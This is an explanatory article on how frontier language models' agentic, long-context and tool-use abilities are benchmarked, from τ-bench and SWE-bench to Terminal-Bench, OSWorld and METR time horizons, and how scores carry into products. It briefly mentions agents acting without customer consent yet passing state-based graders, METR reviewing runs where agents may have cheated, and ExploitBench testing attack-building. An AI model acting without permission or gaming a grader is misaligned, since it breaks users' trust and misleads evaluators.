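# Multi-step agent work, long-context retrieval and tool use in frontier language models: how they are measured and how far the gains carry into products

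## The three capabilities and how a benchmark scores them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Frontier models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon (both from 2026), are the most capable general-purpose ones at a given date. Whether such a model can carry out work as well as answer questions depends largely on three abilities: completing tasks that take many steps, finding and using information in very long inputs, and calling software tools correctly every time. Developers and independent testers measure these abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. A benchmark score can be accurate and still predict little about the product a company builds on the model.

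### From text to action

Models read and write text in tokens, chunks that are often a short word or a piece of a longer one. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. Gemini 4 Argon has a window of one million tokens, or roughly 1,500 A4 pages according to *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*, a page from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of models. Instructions, documents, the user's messages and the record of earlier steps must all fit in the window.

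On its own a model can only write. A tool call turns writing into action: the model produces a structured request in an agreed format, and ordinary software runs it. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a simulated shop and a simulated airline to test customer-service agents. In the shop, the call that returns a delivered item looks like this, with a shortened result below it:

```
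return_delivered_order_items(
    item_ids=["2366567022"],
    order_id="#W2890441",
    payment_method_id="credit_card_1061405")

{"order_id": "#W2890441", "status": "return requested", ...}
```

If the payment method is not on the customer's profile, the function returns an error and does not change the database. Many of the shop's and the airline's rules have no such check, so the model has to follow them without help.

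An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it stops or reaches a limit. The limit was 30 actions per task in τ-bench, and Artificial Analysis now allows 500 turns on AA-Briefcase, its test of office work. The scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that supplies the prompts, tools, memory and loop. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt.

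### What each capability means

Multi-step agentic work is the ability to reach a required outcome through many actions that depend on one another. Only the outcome counts, so an agent can take unnecessary steps or correct a mistake and still succeed, but it fails if its last step ruins the result, even after nineteen good ones.

Long-context retrieval is the ability to find the relevant parts of a long input and use them correctly. The whole input may be in the context window, or it may be in a store that the agent searches piece by piece. In either case, an agent can find the right passage and then misapply it.

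Tool-use reliability is the ability to make calls that are correct, permitted and repeatable. A correct call names the right function and fills in the right values. A permitted call is one that the rules allow at that moment. For example, *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) counts how often an agent changes a bank's records before verifying the customer's identity. Measuring repeatability requires several runs of the same task, and a common measure is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all k separate attempts.

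### A refund, step by step

With a little adaptation, one of the shop tasks in τ-bench needs all three capabilities at once. A customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy allows one return or one exchange per delivered order, so she can't do both, and she prefers whichever saves her more money. The return would save her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64.

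In the original, the policy is short and sits in the agent's instructions. Suppose instead that the shop's rulebook is as large as the simulated bank's in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), which has 698 documents and about 195,000 tokens. The agent then has to search the rulebook, and the job takes six tool calls.

1. Find the customer's ID from her name and postcode.
2. Search the rulebook for the rules on returns and exchanges.
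3. Fetch the order, and see that it has arrived and how she paid.
4. Fetch the prices of pet beds.
5. Fetch the prices of office chairs.
6. After telling her both sums and getting an explicit yes, file the return to her credit card.

Only the sixth call changes anything. The order's status goes from "delivered" to "return requested", and the grader looks for exactly that change.

An agent can fail this task in retrieval, tool use or multi-step work. If its search misses the one-per-order rule and it exchanges the pet bed and chair first, the refund is no longer possible, and the failure is in retrieval. Sending 8310926033 in the last call is a tool error, because that number identifies water bottles as a product, while 2366567022 identifies the blue steel bottle she bought. The policy warns agents not to confuse the two. Filing the return before she says yes is also a tool failure, even if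 every value in the call is right. An agent that handles the bottle but forgets the furniture has failed at multi-step work.

Some failures fall into two categories. An agent that has the one-per-order rule in its context and exchanges the furniture anyway has failed to use what it found and has also made a call that prevents the right one. GPT-4o did something similar in τ-bench when it exchanged one item from an order and the rules then blocked the exchange of the other. Yao and colleagues read 36 of that model's failed trajectories in the shop and attributed 55% to wrong values or wrong information, 25% to wrong decisions about what the rules required, and 19% to requests only partly carried out.

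Experiments can separate these capabilities better than reading can. Shi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the same 97 banking tasks in several ways. It completed 25.5% when it searched the documents through a command line, and 32.7% when it was given exactly the documents each task needed. (The best model under the second condition, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 39.7%.) With the whole rulebook in its context window, GPT-5.2 completed only about 12%, even though everything fitted. So having to search reduced its score and surplus text reduced it more, but it failed about two thirds of the tasks even with the right documents. These tasks are harder than the refund, with an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls each, and the models date from the start of 2026 or before.

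A benchmark's name is a poor guide to which ability it measures. When Yao and colleagues deleted the policy from the agent's instructions, GPT-4o's success rate on the shop tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, because most of its successes there came from common sense about how shops work. On the airline tasks, where the rules on baggage and cancellation are too arbitrary to guess, the same deletion cut the success rate from 33.2% to 10.8%.

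### Tasks, graders and error bars

Every benchmark has a task set, an environment in which the agent acts, and a grader, which is a program, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. The shop part of τ-bench has 115 tasks. Its environment consists of 500 customers, 50 products, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, plus a language model that plays the customer from a hidden script. The usual headline figure is the success rate, the average share of individual attempts that succeed.

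That figure has a margin of error, which press releases tend to leave out. GPT-5.2's 25.5% on the banking tasks is 99 successes in 388 attempts, four for each task. For a success rate p on n independent tasks, a rough 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which for 97 tasks gives 25.5% plus or minus 8.7 points. Repeating each task narrows the interval somewhat but adds no new tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had 96 successes, and a difference of three is too small to justify ranking one model above the other.

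The reliability of a score also depends on the grader. Unit tests are short programs that check whether code, or the state of a machine, meets the task's requirements. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks, an agent passes a task only if every test passes, and the tests run in a container separate from the agent's environment. Tests can also check for damage. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) notes in its comparison of agent benchmarks that the tests in AppWorld, where agents write programs to operate simulated apps, check for unintended changes as well as completion.

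Checking the final state of the database suits jobs like the refund. Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that only one final state is correct, however the conversation goes, and a program compares it with the state the agent leaves. For the bank, *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that all but one of the 97 tasks can be graded this way. The method is fast and objective, but it doesn't check how the agent reached the result. An agent that files the return without asking leaves the same database as one that asked, so both pass. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a pass may be necessary but not sufficient for a good episode. AutomationBench-AA, a test of workflows across simulated business apps such as Gmail and Salesforce, partly addresses this with guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the agent must not break. An agent that breaks one guardrail scores zero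 for the task.

Text matching checks whether the agent's replies contain specific text. In the refund task, the grader searches for "54.04" and "41.64", so an agent that swapped the two sums would still pass this check.

Long written answers have to be read to be scored, and it is cheap to have another model read them. GDP.pdf, a benchmark by the data company Surge AI, asks professional questions about 4,592 pages of PDF documents. In Artificial Analysis's version, a model judges each answer against expert-written criteria, 1,275 of them over 100 tasks, and an answer passes only if it meets all the criteria for its task. This rule is severe, because with about 13 criteria per task, a model that met each one 95% of the time, independently, would pass only about half its attempts. The judge is given the answer and a single criterion but never the source document, so a false statement that no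 criterion covers doesn't lower the score. A model may also favour work from its own family, so AA-Briefcase uses judges from three different companies.

Human experts are slow and expensive, so automated benchmarks use them mostly to write and check the tasks. Two reviewers audited each of Shi and colleagues' banking tasks. Annotators with customer-service experience then read 194 conversations to check whether the simulated customer had behaved correctly. In four of them, its errors were so serious that even a faultless agent would have failed.

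Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that top scores get too close to the maximum to tell models apart. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that this usually takes one to three years. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from its index because it had saturated.

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data or within the model's reach during the test. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination, so it built a new version using flaws from the previous three months.

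### One number from many tests

Individual tests become less useful over time, so trackers combine several. Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests in four categories, with each category weighted at 25%.

| Category | Test | What the model does | Main grader | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Office tasks from multi-week projects | Model judges | 15% |
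| | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | Final state | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | Questions on long documents | Model judge | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source projects | Tests and model judge | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line jobs | Unit tests | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research workflows | Unit tests | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics problems | Answer-checking server | 10% |
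| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | Model judge | 15% |
| | HLE-Diamond | Expert exam questions | Model judge | 10% |

Agent tasks make up 60% of the index, and GDP.pdf, the only test purely of reading a long input, makes up 5%. The index mostly measures multi-step work and knowledge. Its contents also change often. Artificial Analysis has published both 57 and 53 for GPT-6 Astra at its maximum effort setting, presumably under different versions of the index. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a gallery of model designs, warns that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as much as in the models.

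The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) lets the data set the weights. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the method, which resembles the statistics that exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is how steeply the score rises with capability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on the one with slope 0.08 and 72% on the one with slope 0.21. The curve flattens far from the 50% point, and at the high end this describes saturation, where models of quite different capability all score near 100%.

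Epoch AI fits all these values together and reports each model's capability with a 90% credible interval. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 264 models and 59 tests, including METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete at a stated success rate. The index can span years because no model has to be tested on every benchmark. It uses each model's highest score across settings, so it reflects the model's best performance. Epoch AI also acknowledges that developers can inflate their models' scores by optimising for particular benchmarks.

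### The tested model and the sold product

A benchmark score measures a model in a particular scaffold at a particular setting, and customers usually get a different combination. Artificial Analysis runs Terminal-Bench in a scaffold called mini-swe-agent, which always shows the model its full, unsummarised transcript. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, has a feature, introduced as experimental, that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes when the context window fills up and search earlier windows. For GDP.pdf, Artificial Analysis extracts the text itself and avoids the developers' own document-upload features because these "sit above the model layer". This makes the comparison between models fairer, but a customer who uploads a PDF gets the upload feature as well as the model.

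Settings matter as much. GPT-6 Astra scores 57 at maximum effort and 43 at low effort on Artificial Analysis's index, and a product may use the cheaper setting. The model's perfect score on ExploitBench came from a version without production safeguards. Gemini 4 Argon had an index score on 30 September 2026, when only selected users had access to it (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

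The simulated customers also differ from real ones. Shi and colleagues note that they lack varied expertise, local turns of phrase, bad grammar and the vagueness of real requests. A shop that buys a refund agent will have customers with all of these traits, and the agent will have to work with the shop's own rules and order system.

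## Benchmark scores on multi-step work: code, terminals, browsers and desktops

The shop refund takes six tool calls. Fixing a bug or closing a month's accounts can take hundreds, and any of them can go wrong. If every step must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, an agent completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ. For 100 steps, this is about 0.37 when p is 0.99 and about 0.90 when p is 0.999.

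Solving pⁿ = 0.5 gives the length of task that such an agent finishes half the time:

n = ln 0.5 / ln p ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p)

If errors are independent, an agent that errs on 1% of its steps has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At an error rate of 0.1%, it has the same chance of completing 693. On a test of single steps, the same improvement would raise the score only from 99% to 99.9%. Scores on long tasks can therefore stay near zero for several generations of models and then rise quickly.

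### Why real agents depart from the formula

Agents notice and repair some of their mistakes. If an agent errs on a fraction e of its steps and repairs a fraction r of those errors, the share of steps with a lasting error is e(1 − r). With e at 1% and r at 90%, that share is 0.1%, so the agent finishes about 90% of its 100-step tasks. An agent can repair an error only if it can detect the error and undo it. A coding agent can usually do both, because a failed test prints a message and the agent can edit the file again. The refund agent can do neither if it files the exchange first, because the database accepts the call and the shop's rules then block the return.

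Steps are also not independent. An agent that makes no errors on half of its 100-step tasks and errs on 2% of the steps in the other half has an average error rate of 1%. It completes about 57% of the tasks, compared with 37% if every step had an independent 1% chance of error. Clustered errors lower the success rate less because many of them fall in tasks that had already failed.

In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) sorted the failed runs of one agent (Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.7) on a set of professional tasks. About three quarters were failures of understanding or approach rather than slips. The agent lacked specialist knowledge and tended to improvise a script where a professional would have used the proper software. An agent that makes that choice early can fail even if it carries out every later step correctly.

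### Repository issues: SWE-bench

Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues published SWE-bench in October 2023. It contains 2,294 issues (reports of bugs or missing features) from 12 open-source Python projects, each paired with the change the project's developers made in response. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch.

One task comes from Astropy, a library for astronomers. A user had reported that `separability_matrix`, a function that works out which outputs of a mathematical model depend on which inputs, gave wrong answers when one combined model sat inside another. The developers fixed it by changing one line, which had filled part of a matrix with 1s instead of copying in the inner model's values. The grader applies the agent's patch and runs 15 unit tests. Two of them, which the agent never sees, fail on the old code and must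 now pass. The other 13 passed before and must still pass, which catches patches that fix the bug but break something else.

The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. A search program picked out some files and the model wrote its patch in a single pass, so it wasn't working as an agent. In 2024 the SWE-bench team built SWE-agent, a scaffold that runs a model in a loop with commands for viewing and editing files. GPT-4 Turbo resolved 12.5% of the issues with it, against 1.3% without the loop. A good part of the early rise in scores came from software around the model.

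Some SWE-bench issues were too vague to solve, and some tests rejected correct patches. In August 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers screen a sample of the tasks, and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on it with the best scaffold then available. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.6% in early 2026. By June, R&D World (2026) listed scores of 88.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 95.5% for Mythos 5, its less restricted counterpart. The Anthropic figures are averages over five trials at maximum effort, according to Digital Applied (2026).

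SWE-bench Verified is no longer useful for ranking frontier models. A model that scores 95% fails only 25 of the 500 tasks, and a half-point gap between two models is a difference of two or three tasks. Later audits also found faulty tests and leaked solutions in the set.

The data company Scale AI released a harder version, SWE-bench Pro, in September 2025. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 projects, some of them private commercial code, and the reference fixes average about 107 lines across four files. The grading works the same way. GPT-5 led at first with 23.3%. GPT-5.2-Codex reached 56.4% in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding*, 2025). Mythos 5 reached 80.3% in June 2026, leaving little room to measure further improvement only nine months after the benchmark's release. The results that Anthropic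 published for Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI for GPT-6 Astra and Google DeepMind for Gemini 4 do not include any of the SWE-bench sets.

The replacement benchmarks are becoming outdated just as quickly. DeepSWE v1.1, a test of longer engineering jobs, at first separated models better than the older SWE-bench Pro. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, six mid-priced models scored between 12% and 67% on DeepSWE and between 54% and 65% on SWE-bench Pro. But by September, the six models in OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra all scored between 67% and 74% on DeepSWE. One of them, the small model Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 73.8%, almost the same as GPT-6 Astra's 74.1%, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0, in the same table, the two scored 19.1% and 57.9%.

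### The command line: Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench gives an agent a computer that it controls only by typing commands. In an early task, the agent must set up a server so that when a user sends a file to a code repository, the file appears at a certain web address. The agent can use any method, and the test checks the result by sending a file containing "hello world" and then requesting the page.

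The Terminal-Bench team launched the benchmark in May 2025 with 80 tasks, each with its own isolated environment, a human-checked solution and a set of tests. Claude Opus 4, running in Claude Code, scored 43.2% that month. Version 2.0 followed in November with 89 harder tasks, and *Terminal-Bench* (2026) reported that no frontier agent reached 65% on it. By June 2026 the leading models scored between 82% and 88% on version 2.1.

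Then the team made the test harder again, and the scores fell.

| Version | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Leading score among those cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 82.7% | 84.3% | 88.0% (Mythos 5) |
| 3.0 | 21.1% | 33.8% | 34.4% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| 4.0 | – | 44.5% | 65.2% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |

The figures for version 3.0 come from the Terminal-Bench team, and those for 4.0 from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Fable 5's score fell and recovered over the summer because the tasks changed, with no change in its ability. Version 3.0 had new tasks, and version 4.0 dropped eight and repaired 19 that had faulty instructions, environments or tests. Two of the eight were dropped because they were saturated, which the Terminal-Bench team defines as every size of model in every family of the latest generation solving the task five times out of five. Scores can't be meaningfully compared across versions,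 but within version 4.0 they rose clearly. OpenAI's own models went from 37.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 57.9% with GPT-6 Astra.

The margins are wide. With 66 tasks, the rough 95% interval around Gemini 4 Carbon's 65.2% is plus or minus 11.5 points, and GPT-6 Astra's 59.1% in the same set of runs falls well inside it. (The models attempt the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison would be somewhat tighter.)

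Scaffolds and safeguards also affect the scores. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% on version 2.1 with OpenAI's own Codex, while Fable 5 scored 84.3% with mini-SWE-agent, according to Agentpedia. The 0.9-point gap is therefore between two pairs of model and scaffold, which is why Epoch AI reports Terminal-Bench results only for such pairs. Digital Applied, citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), reports that a safety filter intervened in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials and the weaker Opus 4.8 finished the task. This probably explains most of the gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Customers would encounter the same filter, so Fable 5's lower score is a better predictor of the product's performance.

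### Desktops: OSWorld

In April 2024 Tianbao Xie and colleagues published OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks on a real desktop with a browser, office programs and a file manager. The agent receives screenshots and sends back mouse movements and keystrokes. In one task, it has to update a bookkeeping sheet from a folder of recent receipts by opening the receipts, reading the amounts and entering them in the right cells. The grader checks only the saved spreadsheet.

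The best model in the OSWorld paper, a version of GPT-4, completed 12.2% of the tasks, while people completed about 72%. In 2025 the developers repaired many of the tasks and graders and renamed the benchmark OSWorld-Verified. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both scored 85.0% on it in June 2026. That is higher than the human score, but people were tested on the original version.

OSWorld 2.0 has longer tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%, both with partial credit. In OpenAI's simulation of response times, Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75. An agent can earn credit for filling in nine of a form's ten fields, even if the form is useless without the tenth, so 72.6% is not the share of tasks that Astra completed. On version 2.1, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 89.3% for that model, again with partial credit and only on tasks that work without an internet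 connection.

Developers report different OSWorld scores for the same model. Anthropic puts Fable 5.1 at 83.5% on the offline part of OSWorld 2.1, while Google DeepMind puts it at 76.8%. Differences in test setup could produce such a gap. According to its footnotes, OpenAI used the official settings for Claude models on version 2.0, not the modified tasks and grading that Anthropic had described in its system card.

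### Web research: GAIA and BrowseComp

GAIA, which Grégoire Mialon and colleagues published in November 2023, has 466 questions that are simple for a person with a browser and enough time. One asks how many patients a particular clinical trial on acne enrolled, as listed on the US National Institutes of Health website. The answer is a single number and must match exactly. GPT-4 with plugins got about 15% of the questions right, and people got 92%. The *Provider* page for Google on Princeton's HAL agent leaderboard shows 52.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 76.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 79.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three scores are below the human figure, and developers no longer include GAIA in their release tables.

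OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025 and designed it to be hard for people too. Question writers produced its 1,266 questions by starting from a fact and working backwards to a question whose answer is hard to find but easy to check. One question asks for a paper from a particular language-technology conference whose first author was an undergraduate at Dartmouth College and whose fourth author was an undergraduate at the University of Pennsylvania. Human testers gave up on about 70% of the questions after two hours. A model grades the agent's short answer by comparing it with the reference answer.

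On BrowseComp, GPT-4o with browsing scored 1.9%, and Deep Research, an OpenAI agent trained for this kind of search, scored 51.5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5%, Claude Opus 5 90.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 90.4%, so the benchmark no longer separates the leading models. Mythos 5 had scored 88.0% in June as a single agent and 93.3% when several agents shared the search. The model was the same in both runs, so the 5.3-point gain came from how Anthropic organised the work.

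BrowseComp tests persistence more than judgement. Each question has one correct answer, which the agent can recognise because it fits every clue. An agent asked to summarise the evidence on a drug has no similar way to tell when to stop searching.

### Longer work: Agents' Last Exam

Sun and colleagues, a group led from the University of California, Berkeley, released Agents' Last Exam in June 2026. They argue that AI systems keep beating benchmarks with little effect on the economy because the benchmarks leave out most economically valuable work. They divided the computer-based part of the US classification of occupations into 55 subfields, from law to manufacturing, and more than 250 experts submitted projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks. This produced 1,490 tasks. The group published 150 and kept the rest private to limit contamination.

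The agent works on a virtual machine with the profession's software installed. It can read the input files and write to an output folder, but it can't see the reference solution. Most tasks have a two-stage grader. For a program that steers a cutting machine, for example, the grader first checks whether the tool collides with anything, and gives a score of zero if it does. Otherwise, it measures how closely the finished surface matches the reference. Models judge a minority of tasks, such as those involving video clips, by answering narrow yes-or-no questions.

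GPT-5.5 in Codex was the strongest combination in June, fully passing 24.0% of the public tasks. It passed 38.1% of the easiest tier, 22.7% of the middle tier and none of the 38 hardest tasks, of which no combination passed more than one. The same pairing scored 82% on Terminal-Bench but only 23.3% on the 105 tasks in this benchmark that run on Linux and need no graphical desktop, so using a graphical desktop can't explain the drop. Knowing how to operate a computer was not enough to pass these tasks, which fits the failures of understanding that Sun and colleagues found.

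Spending more did not raise the pass rate much. Fable 5 in Claude Code passed 22.0% for about $2,400 over the three tiers, while GPT-5.5 in the code editor Cursor passed 20.7% for about $180.

Newer scores look far higher, partly because they are calculated differently. Google DeepMind reports 77.4% for Gemini 4 Carbon on version 1.1, but that score includes partial credit, whereas the earlier 24.0% was the share of tasks passed in full. In June, GPT-5.5 in Codex had a mean score of 64.7% in the easiest tier and a pass rate of 38.1%. The tasks have also changed, and version 1.1 has 122, according to Snorkel AI, a data company that helped fund the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra scores 59.3% in OpenAI's September table and 73.1% in Google DeepMind's table for version 1.1.

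Comparisons within one developer's table are safer, and they show progress. OpenAI's September table lists Fable 5 at 48.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 53.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 59.3%. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points while costing less than a third as much to run, and that it led Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points. Fable 5.2's score excludes nine tasks on which a fallback model was used.

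### Simulated companies and businesses

Other successors place the agent inside an invented organisation, and *ShellBench* (2026) describes several of them. TheAgentCompany simulates a software firm and has 175 tasks, with weighted credit for checkpoints within each. AutomationBench, on which AutomationBench-AA is based, has 600 public workflows across 47 apps, with misleading records planted among the real ones.

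AutomationBench scores show one of the clearest rises of 2026. The Fable models' score nearly tripled, from 17.4% for Fable 5 to 31.4% for Fable 5.1 and 51.4% for Fable 5.2. OpenAI's scores rose from 18.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 41.4% with GPT-6 Astra. The workflows contain deliberate traps, and gains this large are hard to attribute to noise. Gemini 4 Carbon, the best model in these tables, still fails 46% of the workflows.

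Vending-Bench 2 runs even longer. The agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year, starting with $500, and its score is its bank balance at the end, not whether it matched a correct final state. A bad supplier contract early on keeps costing the agent money for months.

The table below combines the late-2026 figures from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
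|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to open-source code) | 49.1% | 45.5% | 42.8% | 41.1% |
| FrontierSWE v2 (software engineering) | 69.9% | 62.3% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | – | 59.6% | 59.1% | 65.2% |
| OSWorld 2.1 (offline, partial credit) | 89.3% | 87.2% | 79.5–80.9% | 81.5% |
| AutomationBench | 51.4% | 42.5% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 (score) | – | 71.6% | 73.1% | 77.4% |
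| Vending-Bench 2 (final balance) | – | $9,235 | $15,515 | $16,484 |

The models' ranking changes from one benchmark to another. Opus 5.5 beats Gemini 4 Carbon at operating a desktop but ends the year-long vending test with little more than half as much money. Multi-step work evidently involves several abilities, so a buyer who needs one of them should rely on the test closest to that need rather than on the average.

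### Reading a rise

Benchmark scores from 2023 to 2026 support the view that agents have become better at long tasks, but only tasks with a clear request, all the materials provided and a result that a program can check. Scores rose on many tests at once, including tests too new for their answers to have been in the training data, and the simplest explanation is that the agents improved.

Small score increases deserve more suspicion. On Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, which tests research workflows, Fable 5.1 scores 52.6% in Anthropic's table and 43.3% in Google DeepMind's, which uses runs by Artificial Analysis. OpenAI reports a 9-point gain for GPT-6.2 Astra over GPT-6 Astra on the same test, about the size of the gap between the two Fable 5.1 scores. The gain may well be real, since OpenAI presumably ran both of its models in the same way, but a reader who compared figures from different companies'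 pages could see a false gain or miss a real one.

A model that improves on one test may not improve on a related one. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored level with GPT-6 Astra on its index of coding agents, in the same month that OpenAI announced gains in science and professional work. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points below its predecessor, mainly because it left out key facts when answering questions about code.

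Benchmark designers also have to choose tasks whose results a program can check. Sun and colleagues reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because the request gives no criteria for a correct game. They accept a request to reproduce an existing game, since a program can compare the two maps and the characters' attributes. Game studios pay their designers mostly for open-ended work like the rejected request. Automatic checks are also limited for bug fixes, where a patch can pass every hidden test and still be one that the project's maintainers would refuse to merge.

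## Measuring agents by how long the task takes a person

Scores on Terminal-Bench fell sharply when its team introduced harder tasks, but the percentages don't show how much harder the new tasks were. METR, a nonprofit research institute, avoids this problem by measuring every task by the time a skilled person needs to finish it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete about half the time. Because the unit is human time, METR can add harder tasks without changing the scale, so one chart can compare GPT-4 with models released three years later.

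*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, which measures agents by how long the tasks they can complete take a person. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that an agent works alone for eight hours. Doing many short jobs doesn't lengthen the horizon either. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

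### Timed people, repeated runs and a fitted curve

METR's January 2026 suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. The review *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes one of the longer tasks, speeding up a Python program with a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours. METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.

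To find a task's length, METR pays professionals to attempt it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. The length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so one success in one hour and another in four hours give a length of two hours. If nobody has succeeded or tried, a researcher estimates the length. Because the professionals have never seen the code before and are slower than someone who knew the project would be, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer.

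METR then uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold for the agent, and runs the agent six independent times on each task in the main set. (The data behind one of its 2026 analyses typically had eight runs per task.) Software and people look for runs in which the agent may have cheated, and several reviewers decide the score of each suspect run.

The last step is to fit a curve. If t is the task's length in human time, the agent's predicted probability of success is

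p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Here h is the 50% horizon, and the slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For each agent, METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Many of the tasks are similar to one another. They fall into about 80 families, and METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of sixteen tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To estimate the margin of error, METR randomly resamples the families, tasks and attempts many times and refits the curve each time.

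Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

### Claude Opus 4.6 on the curve

METR first reported a 50% horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6 and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes, the figures listed in Wikipedia's *METR*. In minutes, these are 870 and 63, which is enough to recover the slope:

β = ln 4 / ln(870/63) ≈ 0.53

With h and β known, the curve gives a success rate for a task of any length. The table compares it with a simpler model, in which the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute's worth of human work. This is the formula pⁿ from the discussion of multi-step tasks, with minutes in place of steps. The simpler model gives a success rate of 0.5^(t/h), so its 80% horizon is always ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 that would be 4 hours 40 minutes, but the reported 80% horizon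 is only 0.07 of the 50% horizon.

| Length of task for a person | Success on METR's curve | Success at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% | 99.6% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 95% |
| 8 hours | 58% | 68% |
| 14.5 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 37% | 15% |

METR's curve is much flatter than a constant failure rate would produce. Opus 4.6 fails one-hour tasks about four times as often as a constant rate implies, but it should do better than that rate implies on week-long tasks. The week-long figure in the last row is an extrapolation, because the suite had no task over 30 hours.

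Length is only part of what makes a task hard for an agent. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent's average success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer because some long tasks are easy for it and some short ones are too hard.

The fitting method also flattens the curve. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on the shortest tasks, so a few failures there make it fit poorly. In a March 2026 analysis, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. This lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours (the corrected figure by then) to 9, and nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours. An agent that makes fewer careless mistakes on short tasks can therefore get a shorter headline horizon.

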